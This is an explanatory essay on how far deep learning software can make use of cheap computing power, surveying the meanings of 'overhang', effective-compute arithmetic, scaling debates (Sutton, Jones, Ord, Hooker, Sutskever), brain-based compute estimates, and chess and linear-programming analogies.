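# How far deep learning software can use cheap computing power

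## What it means for software to lag behind hardware

Deep learning is the technique behind nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, from chatbots to the agents that write software. A deep learning program, or model, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. Developers start with random numbers and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts them until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. This procedure consists of an enormous amount of arithmetic, so developers run it on specialised chips that fill large data centres. People in the field call the computing power used for AI *compute*.

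Software lags behind hardware when existing chips could support more capable AI than today's programs achieve on them. The supply of chips is growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Researchers disagree about how far software lags behind hardware, partly because they mean different things by it. People have said that hardware is ahead of software when chips sit in a warehouse, when a program leaves chips waiting half the time, when a developer trains a smaller model than its budget allows, and when the whole field relies on a method that needs a thousand times more arithmetic than one nobody has thought of yet. Each of these needs its own measurement.

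### The basic quantities

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52. FLOP/s measures speed as the number of these operations per second.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 bits. Developers own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, in which a chip with twice the H100's rated speed counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The conversion is rough because it counts only a chip's arithmetic speed. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute, counted by rated speed, grew only 2.6-fold.

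Developers spend compute in three main ways. *Training* adjusts a model's parameters. Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, which is called pre-training. Post-training then shapes their behaviour, for instance by rewarding them for correct answers to mathematics problems (a form of reinforcement learning). Training compute is the total for one finished model. *What Carries Forward?*, a 2026 study of what developers disclose about their models, follows guidance that counts "all model stages", so it includes post-training.

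*Inference* is running the trained model. When somebody asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, the chips compute the reply without changing the model's parameters.

The remaining category is *experimental compute*. A developer with an idea for a new model design first trains a series of trial models, which customers never use, to see whether the idea works. These trials are a large expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development, and that in 2024 most of the research and development share went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so a developer may have to pay for a large trial to learn whether an idea works at that scale.

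Researchers often compare models by their *loss*, a model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. If the next word is "Paris", a model that gave it a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.1 on that word (the negative natural logarithm of 0.9), while one that gave it 10% has a loss of about 2.3. The model's overall loss is the average over millions of words. Models with lower loss are generally more capable.

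In a 2026 guide, Epoch AI defines *software progress* as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Suppose an old method needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 2 × 10^24. The *compute efficiency gain* is then 3. Using the full 6 × 10^24 FLOP with the new method produces a model as good as the old method would have produced with 18 × 10^24. That larger figure is the run's *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Epoch AI estimates that the gain grows several-fold each year, with very wide error bars.

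### Three meanings of "overhang"

Writers on AI usually call this kind of untapped potential an *overhang*. They use "hardware overhang", "compute overhang" and "computing overhang" more or less interchangeably, and "overhang" has at least three meanings.

One meaning goes back at least to October 2010, when Anders Sandberg, in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk that he and Carl Shulman had just given. They asked which ingredient of human-level AI would arrive last. If it is hardware, the first such AI will run on roughly the biggest machine its builders can afford, leaving little computing power for further copies. If it is software, and chips improve for decades before anyone finds the right idea, the available hardware will be far better than one human-level AI requires. Its builders can then run many copies at once, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg called this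 surplus a "hardware overhang".

Sandberg and Shulman took the software bottleneck seriously because computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. That evidence predates the deep learning boom and bears little on today's software, but the definition remained in use. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, gave it a standard wording in *Hardware overhang* (2018), which describes a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a while.

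This definition concerns *running* AI systems, which with deep learning takes far fewer chips than training them. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 graphics chips to train and about 8 to run. On those numbers, the cluster that trained GPT-4 could have run more than a thousand copies of it. Sandberg's hardware-limited case therefore looks different today, because a developer can spend everything it has on training and still have enough hardware to run a great many copies when training ends.

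In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman extends the idea from chips to the factories that make them. He points out that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch the same production lines to AI chips.

LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, has an entry that defines "computing overhang" in another way: better algorithms come along and get far more out of the machines people already own. Here the amount of hardware hardly matters. The potential lies in arithmetic that a better method would make unnecessary. The entry's example comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, about a benchmark problem in production planning. Between 1988 and 2003 the time to solve it fell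 by a factor of 43 million. Faster machines contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms contributed the other 43,000. (Production planning is not deep learning, and the ratio need not carry over.)

Confusingly, LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* entry cites as its reference a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". The chapter used the phrase much as Sandberg had, to mean cheap computing power that accumulates while the software proves hard to write.

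The remaining meaning of "overhang" comes from arguments about policy. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts says there is an overhang to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable "if they wanted to and were allowed to", especially by using more training compute. The overhang is measured in orders of magnitude. If the largest training run so far used 10^26 FLOP and a developer could immediately do one using 10^28, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

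That measure probably overstates what the developer would gain. *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases for a developer that stops enlarging its training runs for a while. When it resumes, it either jumps to where it would have been without the pause or continues at the old pace from where it stopped. The post places the actual outcome between the two, partly because teams learn from each run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a team that did one of 10^27 FLOP the year before.

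*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies be allowed to use at most 15% of their compute to make models more capable. The rest would go to purposes such as serving customers and safety research. Such a cap would create a policy overhang, because the companies would still have the chips if the cap lapsed.

Because the term has three meanings, misunderstandings are common. The short post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they gave different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers that definition useless, with good reason, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim means nothing unless the methods are specified. The post suggests that if the term must have one official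 meaning, it should be that the largest training runs "could quickly be scaled up", but it recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time.

The replies illustrated the point. One commenter wanted to keep the word for the possibility that one or two easily found insights would allow human-level AI with much less compute than today's largest training runs use. Another listed seven uses for the word, including the chance that a couple of hackers in a garage make a breakthrough and the difference between the compute needed to build a system and to run it.

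The ambiguity can undermine an argument. Suppose every AI chip is busy and every developer trains the largest model it can pay for. The overhang is zero if it means training runs that developers are holding back, but it could be enormous if it means the gains available from undiscovered algorithms.

### Four gaps and one formula

A more careful way to ask how far software lags is to list what goes into a training run:

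effective compute = chips × rated speed × time × utilisation × efficiency gain

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. It is below 100% partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip is rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, so their combined rated speed is 10^20 FLOP/s. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips would do 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. At 40% utilisation they do about 3.1 × 10^26. If the developer then adopts a method three times as efficient, the chips still do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but the result is as good as the old method would have produced with 9.3 × 10^26.

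Four gaps can lower that result, and each affects a different part of the formula. The table starts from the run with the old method and closes one gap at a time.

| Gap | What changes | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None closed | – | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Idle chips | 10,000 unused chips join the run | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Poorly used chips | Utilisation rises from 40% to 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
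| Runs smaller than money allows | The developer uses 300,000 chips | 9.3 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| Wasteful algorithms | Efficiency gain rises from 1 to 3 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^26 |

Idle chips are switched off or have no work to run. Larsen and Dean include downtime, spares kept in case of failure, and new racks that are not yet in use. Idleness reduces either the number of chips in use or the time they run. A chip running somebody else's job is not idle. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, but that alone does not mean the rest is idle.

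A chip's rated speed limits how much software can gain by using it better. If a training run reaches 40% of that speed, perfect utilisation would provide only 2.5 times as much computation. Engineers can measure how close real training runs come to the rated speed.

When a developer's training runs are smaller than it can afford, the reason matters more than the size in judging whether software lags behind hardware. Software is lagging if the developer holds back because a run three times as large would barely improve the model, but not if a regulator has set a limit or the developer would rather use its chips for experiments and customers.

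Wasteful algorithms are the hardest to assess. Tripling an algorithm's efficiency increases effective compute as much as tripling the number of chips, without the extra chips or electricity, but nobody knows how efficient algorithms can become. Researchers can measure how much this year's method improves on an old one, but not how far it falls short of methods that don't exist yet, so any claim about how much improvement remains is partly a guess.

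LessWrong's definition of overhang is about wasteful algorithms, and the policy definition is about small runs. Sandberg's definition compares existing hardware, whether idle or busy with other work, with the hardware a future system would need to run, so it does not fit any single row.

The formula also makes the factors look more separate than they are. Epoch AI notes a problem with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A distilled model can match older models with much less training compute, but a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to surpass the model from that run with another 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying by the apparent efficiency gain therefore gives too high a figure.

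The efficiency gain can also depend on the size of the run. A method that saves a factor of 3 in a small run might save a factor of 10 in a much larger one. The table's last two changes would then together yield more than the product of their separate gains, and a developer with a fixed number of chips would need more hardware to get the full benefit of a better algorithm.

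## The case that more compute drives progress, and the case that its returns are shrinking

The best-known argument that software will be able to use cheap computing power is Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

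He starts from the price of computing, which falls exponentially. A researcher planning a project of a few years treats the available compute as fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, and researchers enjoy it. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, compute becomes far cheaper. The built-in knowledge then stops helping or gets in the way, and a simpler program that can use the extra compute overtakes the original.

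Sutton gives four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants to a US military research competition in the 1970s built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their programs. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, early programs searched images for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks keep only a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies one small filter all over an image.

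Sutton thinks search and learning are the two techniques that can make use of unlimited compute. His cases support ranking these methods above others, but they don't establish how much progress each extra dollar of compute brings. A method can outperform its rivals in every case and still give poor value for each extra dollar if the rivals give even less.

Software doesn't automatically make use of more computing power. People have to invent methods that can use it, such as convolution. In MIT's *Q&A* with Neil Thompson, who studies how computing affects innovation, he says the computing power behind weather prediction has grown a trillionfold, and forecasters had to keep redesigning their algorithms to benefit from each increase of 10 or 100 times. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a note from someone who trains models, similarly argues that bigger deep learning models improve smoothly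 only after their builders have removed the other bottlenecks.

### Jones's prediction

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. Many people had expected a model of that size to disappoint. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written in response, took GPT-3's success as a sign that neural networks would keep gaining new abilities as they were trained with more data and compute.

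Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, concluded that companies could soon pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times the size of GPT-3's, and expected projects at the lower end of that range within months. GPT-3's training had cost an estimated $5 million in compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and about the same on equipment and buildings, so Jones considered spending a billion dollars on a model 100 times larger "entirely plausible right now". Cheaper chips might let the same money buy more than ten times as much compute.

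Jones also looked for obstacles to further scaling. GPT-3's chips amounted to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies scaling up at once could buy out the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips might be much harder than connecting 500. And OpenAI's scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute, was expected to break down at roughly three times GPT-3's compute.

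That last obstacle did not stop GPT-4, which used more than 20 times the compute at which the formula was supposed to fail and was plainly better than GPT-3. Its training compute was about 70 times GPT-3's, close to the hundredfold increase Jones had predicted. But OpenAI did not release it until March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. Nine months after making the prediction, Jones had already conceded that the people who controlled the budgets were much harder to convince than expected.

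Training runs have since grown larger. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw compute of the largest training systems is growing about 160-fold in four years. It also estimates that the data centre built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 to train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. On that path, developers had the hardware for a run 1,000 times the size of GPT-3's by about 2024, so Jones was right about the scale but expected it years too early.

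The delay had a lot to do with doubts about scaling. One reader of Jones's post asked why Google, which had invented the transformer (the network design behind GPT-3), had not already trained something bigger. Another replied that Google's AI laboratories could easily have paid for it but did not think scaling would work. Such doubts have since faded. *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes Samuel Albanie describing colleagues who were publicly sceptical in 2023 and 2024 and began using the systems in their own work in 2025.

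Jones described an overhang in which developers train smaller models than they can afford. As developers spent more on training, the gap narrowed, which left less room for a similar jump.

### The price of the next step

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a gloomier conclusion from the same series of models. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he notes that the improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were both easy to notice, but that each new model took about 70 times as much training compute as its predecessor, rising from 4 × 10^21 FLOP to 3 × 10^23 and then to 2 × 10^25. In most other activities, he argues, needing 70 times the resources for a visible improvement would be a sign that things were going badly.

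Ord thinks the usual graphs make these shrinking returns hard to see. Their horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed amount. A straight rising line means that each equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the compute needed for the one before, though it looks like steady progress. On the curve in OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

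Better algorithms do not change this in Ord's account. He takes an estimate from Epoch AI that they cut the compute needed about threefold a year. That makes every step three times cheaper, but the next step still costs the same multiple of the last. (This assumes that new methods save the same proportion in large runs as in small ones.)

Even if each advance requires multiplying compute, progress can stay steady over time as long as compute keeps multiplying at a steady rate. Suppose a GPT-sized step always takes 70 times the compute. If the compute in the largest runs keeps growing fourfold a year, the rate in Ord's figures, a step will arrive about every three years. Ord accepts this, calling progress over time impressive and criticizing only progress per unit of resources.

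The argument therefore depends on how long compute can keep growing. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys rises only about 1.39-fold a year. Fourfold annual growth in compute therefore requires spending to grow nearly threefold a year, if runs stay the same length and use their chips equally well. At that pace, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to almost $70 billion in four years. If spending then levelled off and only the chips improved, a 70-fold increase in compute would take about 13 years instead of three. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who asked in 2024 whether anyone would really train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that "at some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down."

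Whether anyone pays for more compute depends on what the models earn, and Ord himself makes much of the case against his own view. He says a small rise in a technical score could bring a large rise in revenue, and a system able to replace more than half of human labour would justify a very large bill. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, where Ord answered questions about his essays in early 2026, a reader pointed to OpenAI's argument that better models bring in revenue, which buys the compute for the next ones. This works as long as revenue grows as fast as the cost of each step. The dispute depends on how a model's value rises with its capabilities, and the reader asked whether anyone had evidence on this.

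Ord's later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), extends the argument to reinforcement learning. Developers had recently made large gains by multiplying the compute they spent on it, which was cheap because they had started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the cost of the whole training run by 5.5. Letting models reason for longer still helps, but it adds to the cost of every answer. Ord concludes that developers may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

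Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning rests on a few points read off charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. This is a good answer to the worry that capable AI will stay expensive to use, but a weaker one to Ord's main point, because a developer trying to reach the next level has to pay before the price falls.

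The recent pause in the growth of pre-training may also have a temporary cause. The AI publication Transformer reports the view that companies ran short of chips and meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 graphics chips when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. If the shortage is the reason, growth should resume as new data centres open.

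### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, doubts that size matters as much as the industry believes. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B also beats BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) had already used these examples and shown that they were part of a trend. Over two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, Hooker found that a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model below that size.

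Hooker attributes the change to better techniques. Developers learned to remove duplicates and junk from their training text, to fine-tune models on examples of people's instructions, and to have models reason step by step. These methods add little training compute and improve the results a great deal. She argues that in an era of diminishing returns, such advances "define the rate of return for a given unit of compute". She agrees with Sutton that scaling has brought persuasive gains, but thinks it is popular partly because it suits corporate planning, since proposing a bigger model for a quarterly plan is less risky than proposing an untried method.

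She also objects to how people use scaling laws. These laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and *On the Slow Death of Scaling* calls the results for practical tasks "murky or inconsistent", as quoted in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. A developer can therefore know in advance how well a larger model will predict text without knowing what it will be able to do.

The comparisons between models are weak evidence that size no longer helps. BLOOM dates from 2022 and Aya 23 from 2024, so the smaller model benefited from two more years of research. That is good evidence that methods improved, which believers in scaling do not dispute. To show that size no longer helps, one would have to train a small and a large model with the same methods and find little difference. Parameter count is also a poor measure of compute, because a developer can use a great deal of compute on a small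 model by training it on more text.

The small models may also owe part of their success to large ones. Hooker's own list of techniques includes distillation, in which a small model copies a stronger one, so the small model would be worse if the large one had never been built. But this reply covers only some of the gains, since other techniques, such as deleting duplicate web pages, don't require a large model.

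Hooker is now acting on her view through a new company, Adaption Labs, which aims to build smaller models that adapt to each task as they run (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million for her AI*). She told Kahn that most laboratories would not quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture". Her alternative still uses compute, and she says that using it at inference brings much more benefit than using it for pre-training. She objects to ever-larger training runs, so following her advice could still require a great many chips.

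### Doubts from inside the scaling camp

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later its chief scientist, was an early believer in scaling, so his change of emphasis in November 2025 attracted attention. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

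According to Sutskever, companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, since a larger network given more data and compute will improve. But the supply of text for pre-training is finite, and the training runs are already enormous. He granted that a hundredfold increase would make a difference but doubted that it would transform everything. Five years earlier, Jones had feared an increase of the same size, starting from a model that cost $5 million.

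Sutskever thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that more compute will not fix this. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. A model may excel at programming competitions but, when someone asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first. He sees people as proof that a better way of learning exists, though he allows that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make that way of learning harder to copy.

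Sutskever also thinks that researchers can find better methods without the largest machines. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only because people tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So his argument is stronger when applied to coming up with ideas than to finding out which ones deserve a billion dollars. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, much less than its main rivals, and would benefit if he were right. He accepted that much more compute helps in building the very best system.

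Many people took the interview as an announcement that scaling was over. Within days, Sutskever corrected them, saying that scaling the current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary and is already*, 2025).

Sutton has gone further. According to Patel's summary in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he thinks that language models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will be enough, and that a new design that learns continually will make them obsolete. This is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, where Sutton argued that AI agents should be able to make discoveries for themselves, as people do, and should not have human discoveries built in. A language model starts by learning to predict what people have already written. One can therefore believe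 that compute wins in the long run and still expect today's chatbots to be replaced, as earlier methods were.

### What would change their minds

Sutton's claim is the hardest to refute, because it is about the long run and has no deadline. A clear counterexample would be a program that was built around human knowledge of its subject and kept its lead while compute grew a hundredfold.

Jones proposed a test. If a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 was "not obviously a challenger to human supremacy", progress would hopefully slow to the pace of the 2010s. Developers reached that scale without producing an obvious challenger but kept spending, so neither future Jones imagined came when expected. They had also changed their methods, using far more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so it is no longer clear what counts as a scaled-up GPT-3. Stronger evidence against the view that more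 compute will keep driving progress would be developers with enough money and chips choosing to stop enlarging their training runs because the last increase improved their models too little.

In the discussion thread, Ord expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". If capabilities keep rising at the old pace through 2027 and 2028, and revenue covers the costs, he will have been wrong about how soon those costs would slow progress. He allows, however, that somebody may find a new way to scale.

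Hooker would have to concede if larger models kept or widened their lead over smaller ones on practical tasks when all were trained in the same year, with the same methods and equally good data. Sutskever would have to concede if more of the same training produced a model that could learn an unfamiliar skill as quickly and reliably as the teenager learns to drive.

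## The case that better algorithms could free existing hardware, and the case that they need ever more of it

Sutskever's example of a teenager learning to drive is part of a broader argument. People learn languages, trades and sciences with brains that seem to do much less computation than a large training run. If so, today's training methods may waste most of the arithmetic they do, and existing chips could support far more capable AI if somebody found a better method.

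### The brain as a yardstick

The argument depends on how much computing power it takes to match the brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. A single H100 is rated at that speed.

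A computer running at about 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, would do about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much. A thousand H100 GPUs at 40% utilisation would do 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

Carlsmith did not make this comparison. He asked how fast a computer must be to *run* a program as capable as a brain, and he warned that creating the program might be very hard. But his figure allows for the changes in the brain through which people learn, so multiplying it by the length of a lifetime gives a reasonable first guess at how much computation learning takes.

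The guess is very rough because Carlsmith's range is wide. His shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second across the brain. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gives a probability of less than 10% that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

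| Speed assumed for the brain (FLOP/s) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Grok 4's training compute as a multiple of that total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0005 |

If matching the brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, most of the apparent waste disappears, and some evidence points to a figure that high or higher. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict how cells in the retina fire, and scaling those networks up to a whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires. He also finds the reasons to expect a number below his range more persuasive than the reasons to expect one above it.

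It is also unclear what counts as an operation, since neurons do not multiply decimal numbers. Carlsmith compares this to asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. You might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but the steel bridge does not contain 100,000 bricks, and a cleverer design might need far fewer. Similarly, 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough, but the minimum could be much lower, which supports the view that current software is wasteful.

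Memory limits weaken the case that better algorithms could free existing hardware. A chip that matches the brain's speed on paper may be unable to use that speed on a brain-like program, because it has to fetch numbers from memory and often sits idle until they arrive. A brain stores information in the same place that it processes it. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to rebuild the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

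The 10^24 FLOP in this comparison also leaves out evolution. A language model starts as random numbers, whereas a newborn starts with a brain shaped by natural selection among a vast number of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

How much we can infer from the brain about the compute deep learning needs depends on what a baby inherits. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it cannot contain much of what an adult knows, but it has ample room for an excellent learning procedure. Finding that procedure may have taken more computation than using it does, much as a developer may use more compute for experiments than for the final training run. The brain is therefore decent evidence that a training run could need little compute, but we can learn very little from it about how much compute people would need to discover the method.

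Finally, the comparison between Grok 4 and a 30-year-old is inexact, because some of the model's 500-fold extra compute went into learning from far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime.

### Linear programming and chess

In some fields outside deep learning, better algorithms have done more than better machines. The usual example is a production-planning benchmark in PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US president that took the case from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. Solving the problem would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers alone would have cut the time to about 30 days, and better algorithms cut it from there to a minute.

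Researchers can separate the effects of better algorithms and faster hardware by running old programs on new machines. Slides from the software company Gurobi (2015) describe what appears to be the same problem, with about 1.6 million variables and 400,000 constraints. To measure the progress, the testers ran a 1988 solver on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4.

PCAST presented the case as "just one example", and there is a reason to expect deep learning to be different. The benchmark used linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem already written out in full as simple equations and inequalities. That gives mathematicians a lot of structure to exploit. Developers use deep learning to predict words because nobody can write out the rules that make one word more likely than another.

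Chess is an example closer to AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. Hippke used Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, and imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions it could examine. The experiment showed that a 486 processor from 1994, an ordinary desktop chip, would have been enough.

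Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), found that this answer was too generous. It replaced general speed ratings for old processors with measurements of Stockfish running on them, which moved the date to 1997. With Stockfish, home computers of that year could still have matched Kasparov, which took IBM a supercomputer. The chess programs people actually ran on their PCs did not reach his level until about 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress, down from the 15 suggested by the first test.

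Even the revised figure may slightly overstate the software's contribution. The original test allowed Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which Hippke admitted was "almost unheard of" on a 486. The programmers who improved Stockfish also had modern computers. According to Hippke, they test changes by having the program play thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the machines of 1994. Stockfish might therefore have been very hard to develop on an old computer, even though the finished program runs on one.

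Neural chess programs, which are the most like today's AI, do worse on old machines. Hippke found that on a 200-megahertz Pentium, the neural program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play equally well. Some older machines cannot run a large network at all.

A new program may be better than an old one on any machine, or its developers may have adapted it to the bigger machines they now have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate these two kinds of improvement. He proposed running the new program on old hardware and the old program on new hardware, and working out how much compute each needs to match the other.

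Hippke's results suggest that adaptation matters a lot. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) tested Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. On a PC of its own time, Rebel examined about 90,000 positions a move and was rated 2415. Stockfish 8 reached 2439 with about 17,000 positions, so it was roughly five times as efficient at that level. But when Rebel examined 16 million positions a move, Stockfish 13 could match it with only 20,000, making it 800 times as efficient. The two comparisons use different versions of Stockfish and different rating lists, so the numbers are rough. Still, most of the 800-fold gain seems to appear only on fast computers, because the old program had no good way to use them.

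### Little slack in this approach, much more in another

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that current software needs far more compute than human-level AI should require. But he does not think language models have many inefficiencies left to fix.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One holds that when people adopt a machine learning approach, they soon get close to the best it can do with their data and hardware. The other holds that every approach has a long tail of possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together save orders of magnitude of compute.

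Byrnes sides mostly with the first. He counts the transformer, used with well-chosen settings, as one big improvement, and estimates that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 probably add up to less than a factor of 10. Engineers have also made training run faster on particular chips, but that work has a ceiling, since utilisation cannot exceed 100% and no number takes up less than one bit. (He sets aside better data, which he considers important, and techniques for handling long texts, whose value he does not know how to measure.)

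Byrnes thinks software has nearly caught up with hardware, but only within one approach to AI. He expects researchers to find another approach, closer to how the brain learns, that would need very little compute to train an AI from random starting values to human level. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough, even for training.

The two halves of Byrnes's position support each other. If people quickly exhaust the easy gains in any approach, they will do so in the new one too, and it will soon go from promising to very efficient. This would happen faster if training took little computing power, because researchers could try many variations in the time it takes to train one large language model. Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI not to depend on training data for its abilities, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for better data.

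The history of language models is evidence for only the first half of Byrnes's argument, and he calls it a weak analogy even there. He says he has no experience training language models and attaches "a big 'if'" to his conclusion. He bases the second half on the brain, so the uncertainties in Carlsmith's estimate also apply to his.

Efforts to replace the transformer have so far not supported the case that better algorithms could free existing hardware. Designs such as Mamba and RWKV perform about as well as transformers. That could mean that any learning method runs into similar limits, or just that these designs have too much in common with the transformer, since developers train them all in much the same way on much the same text.

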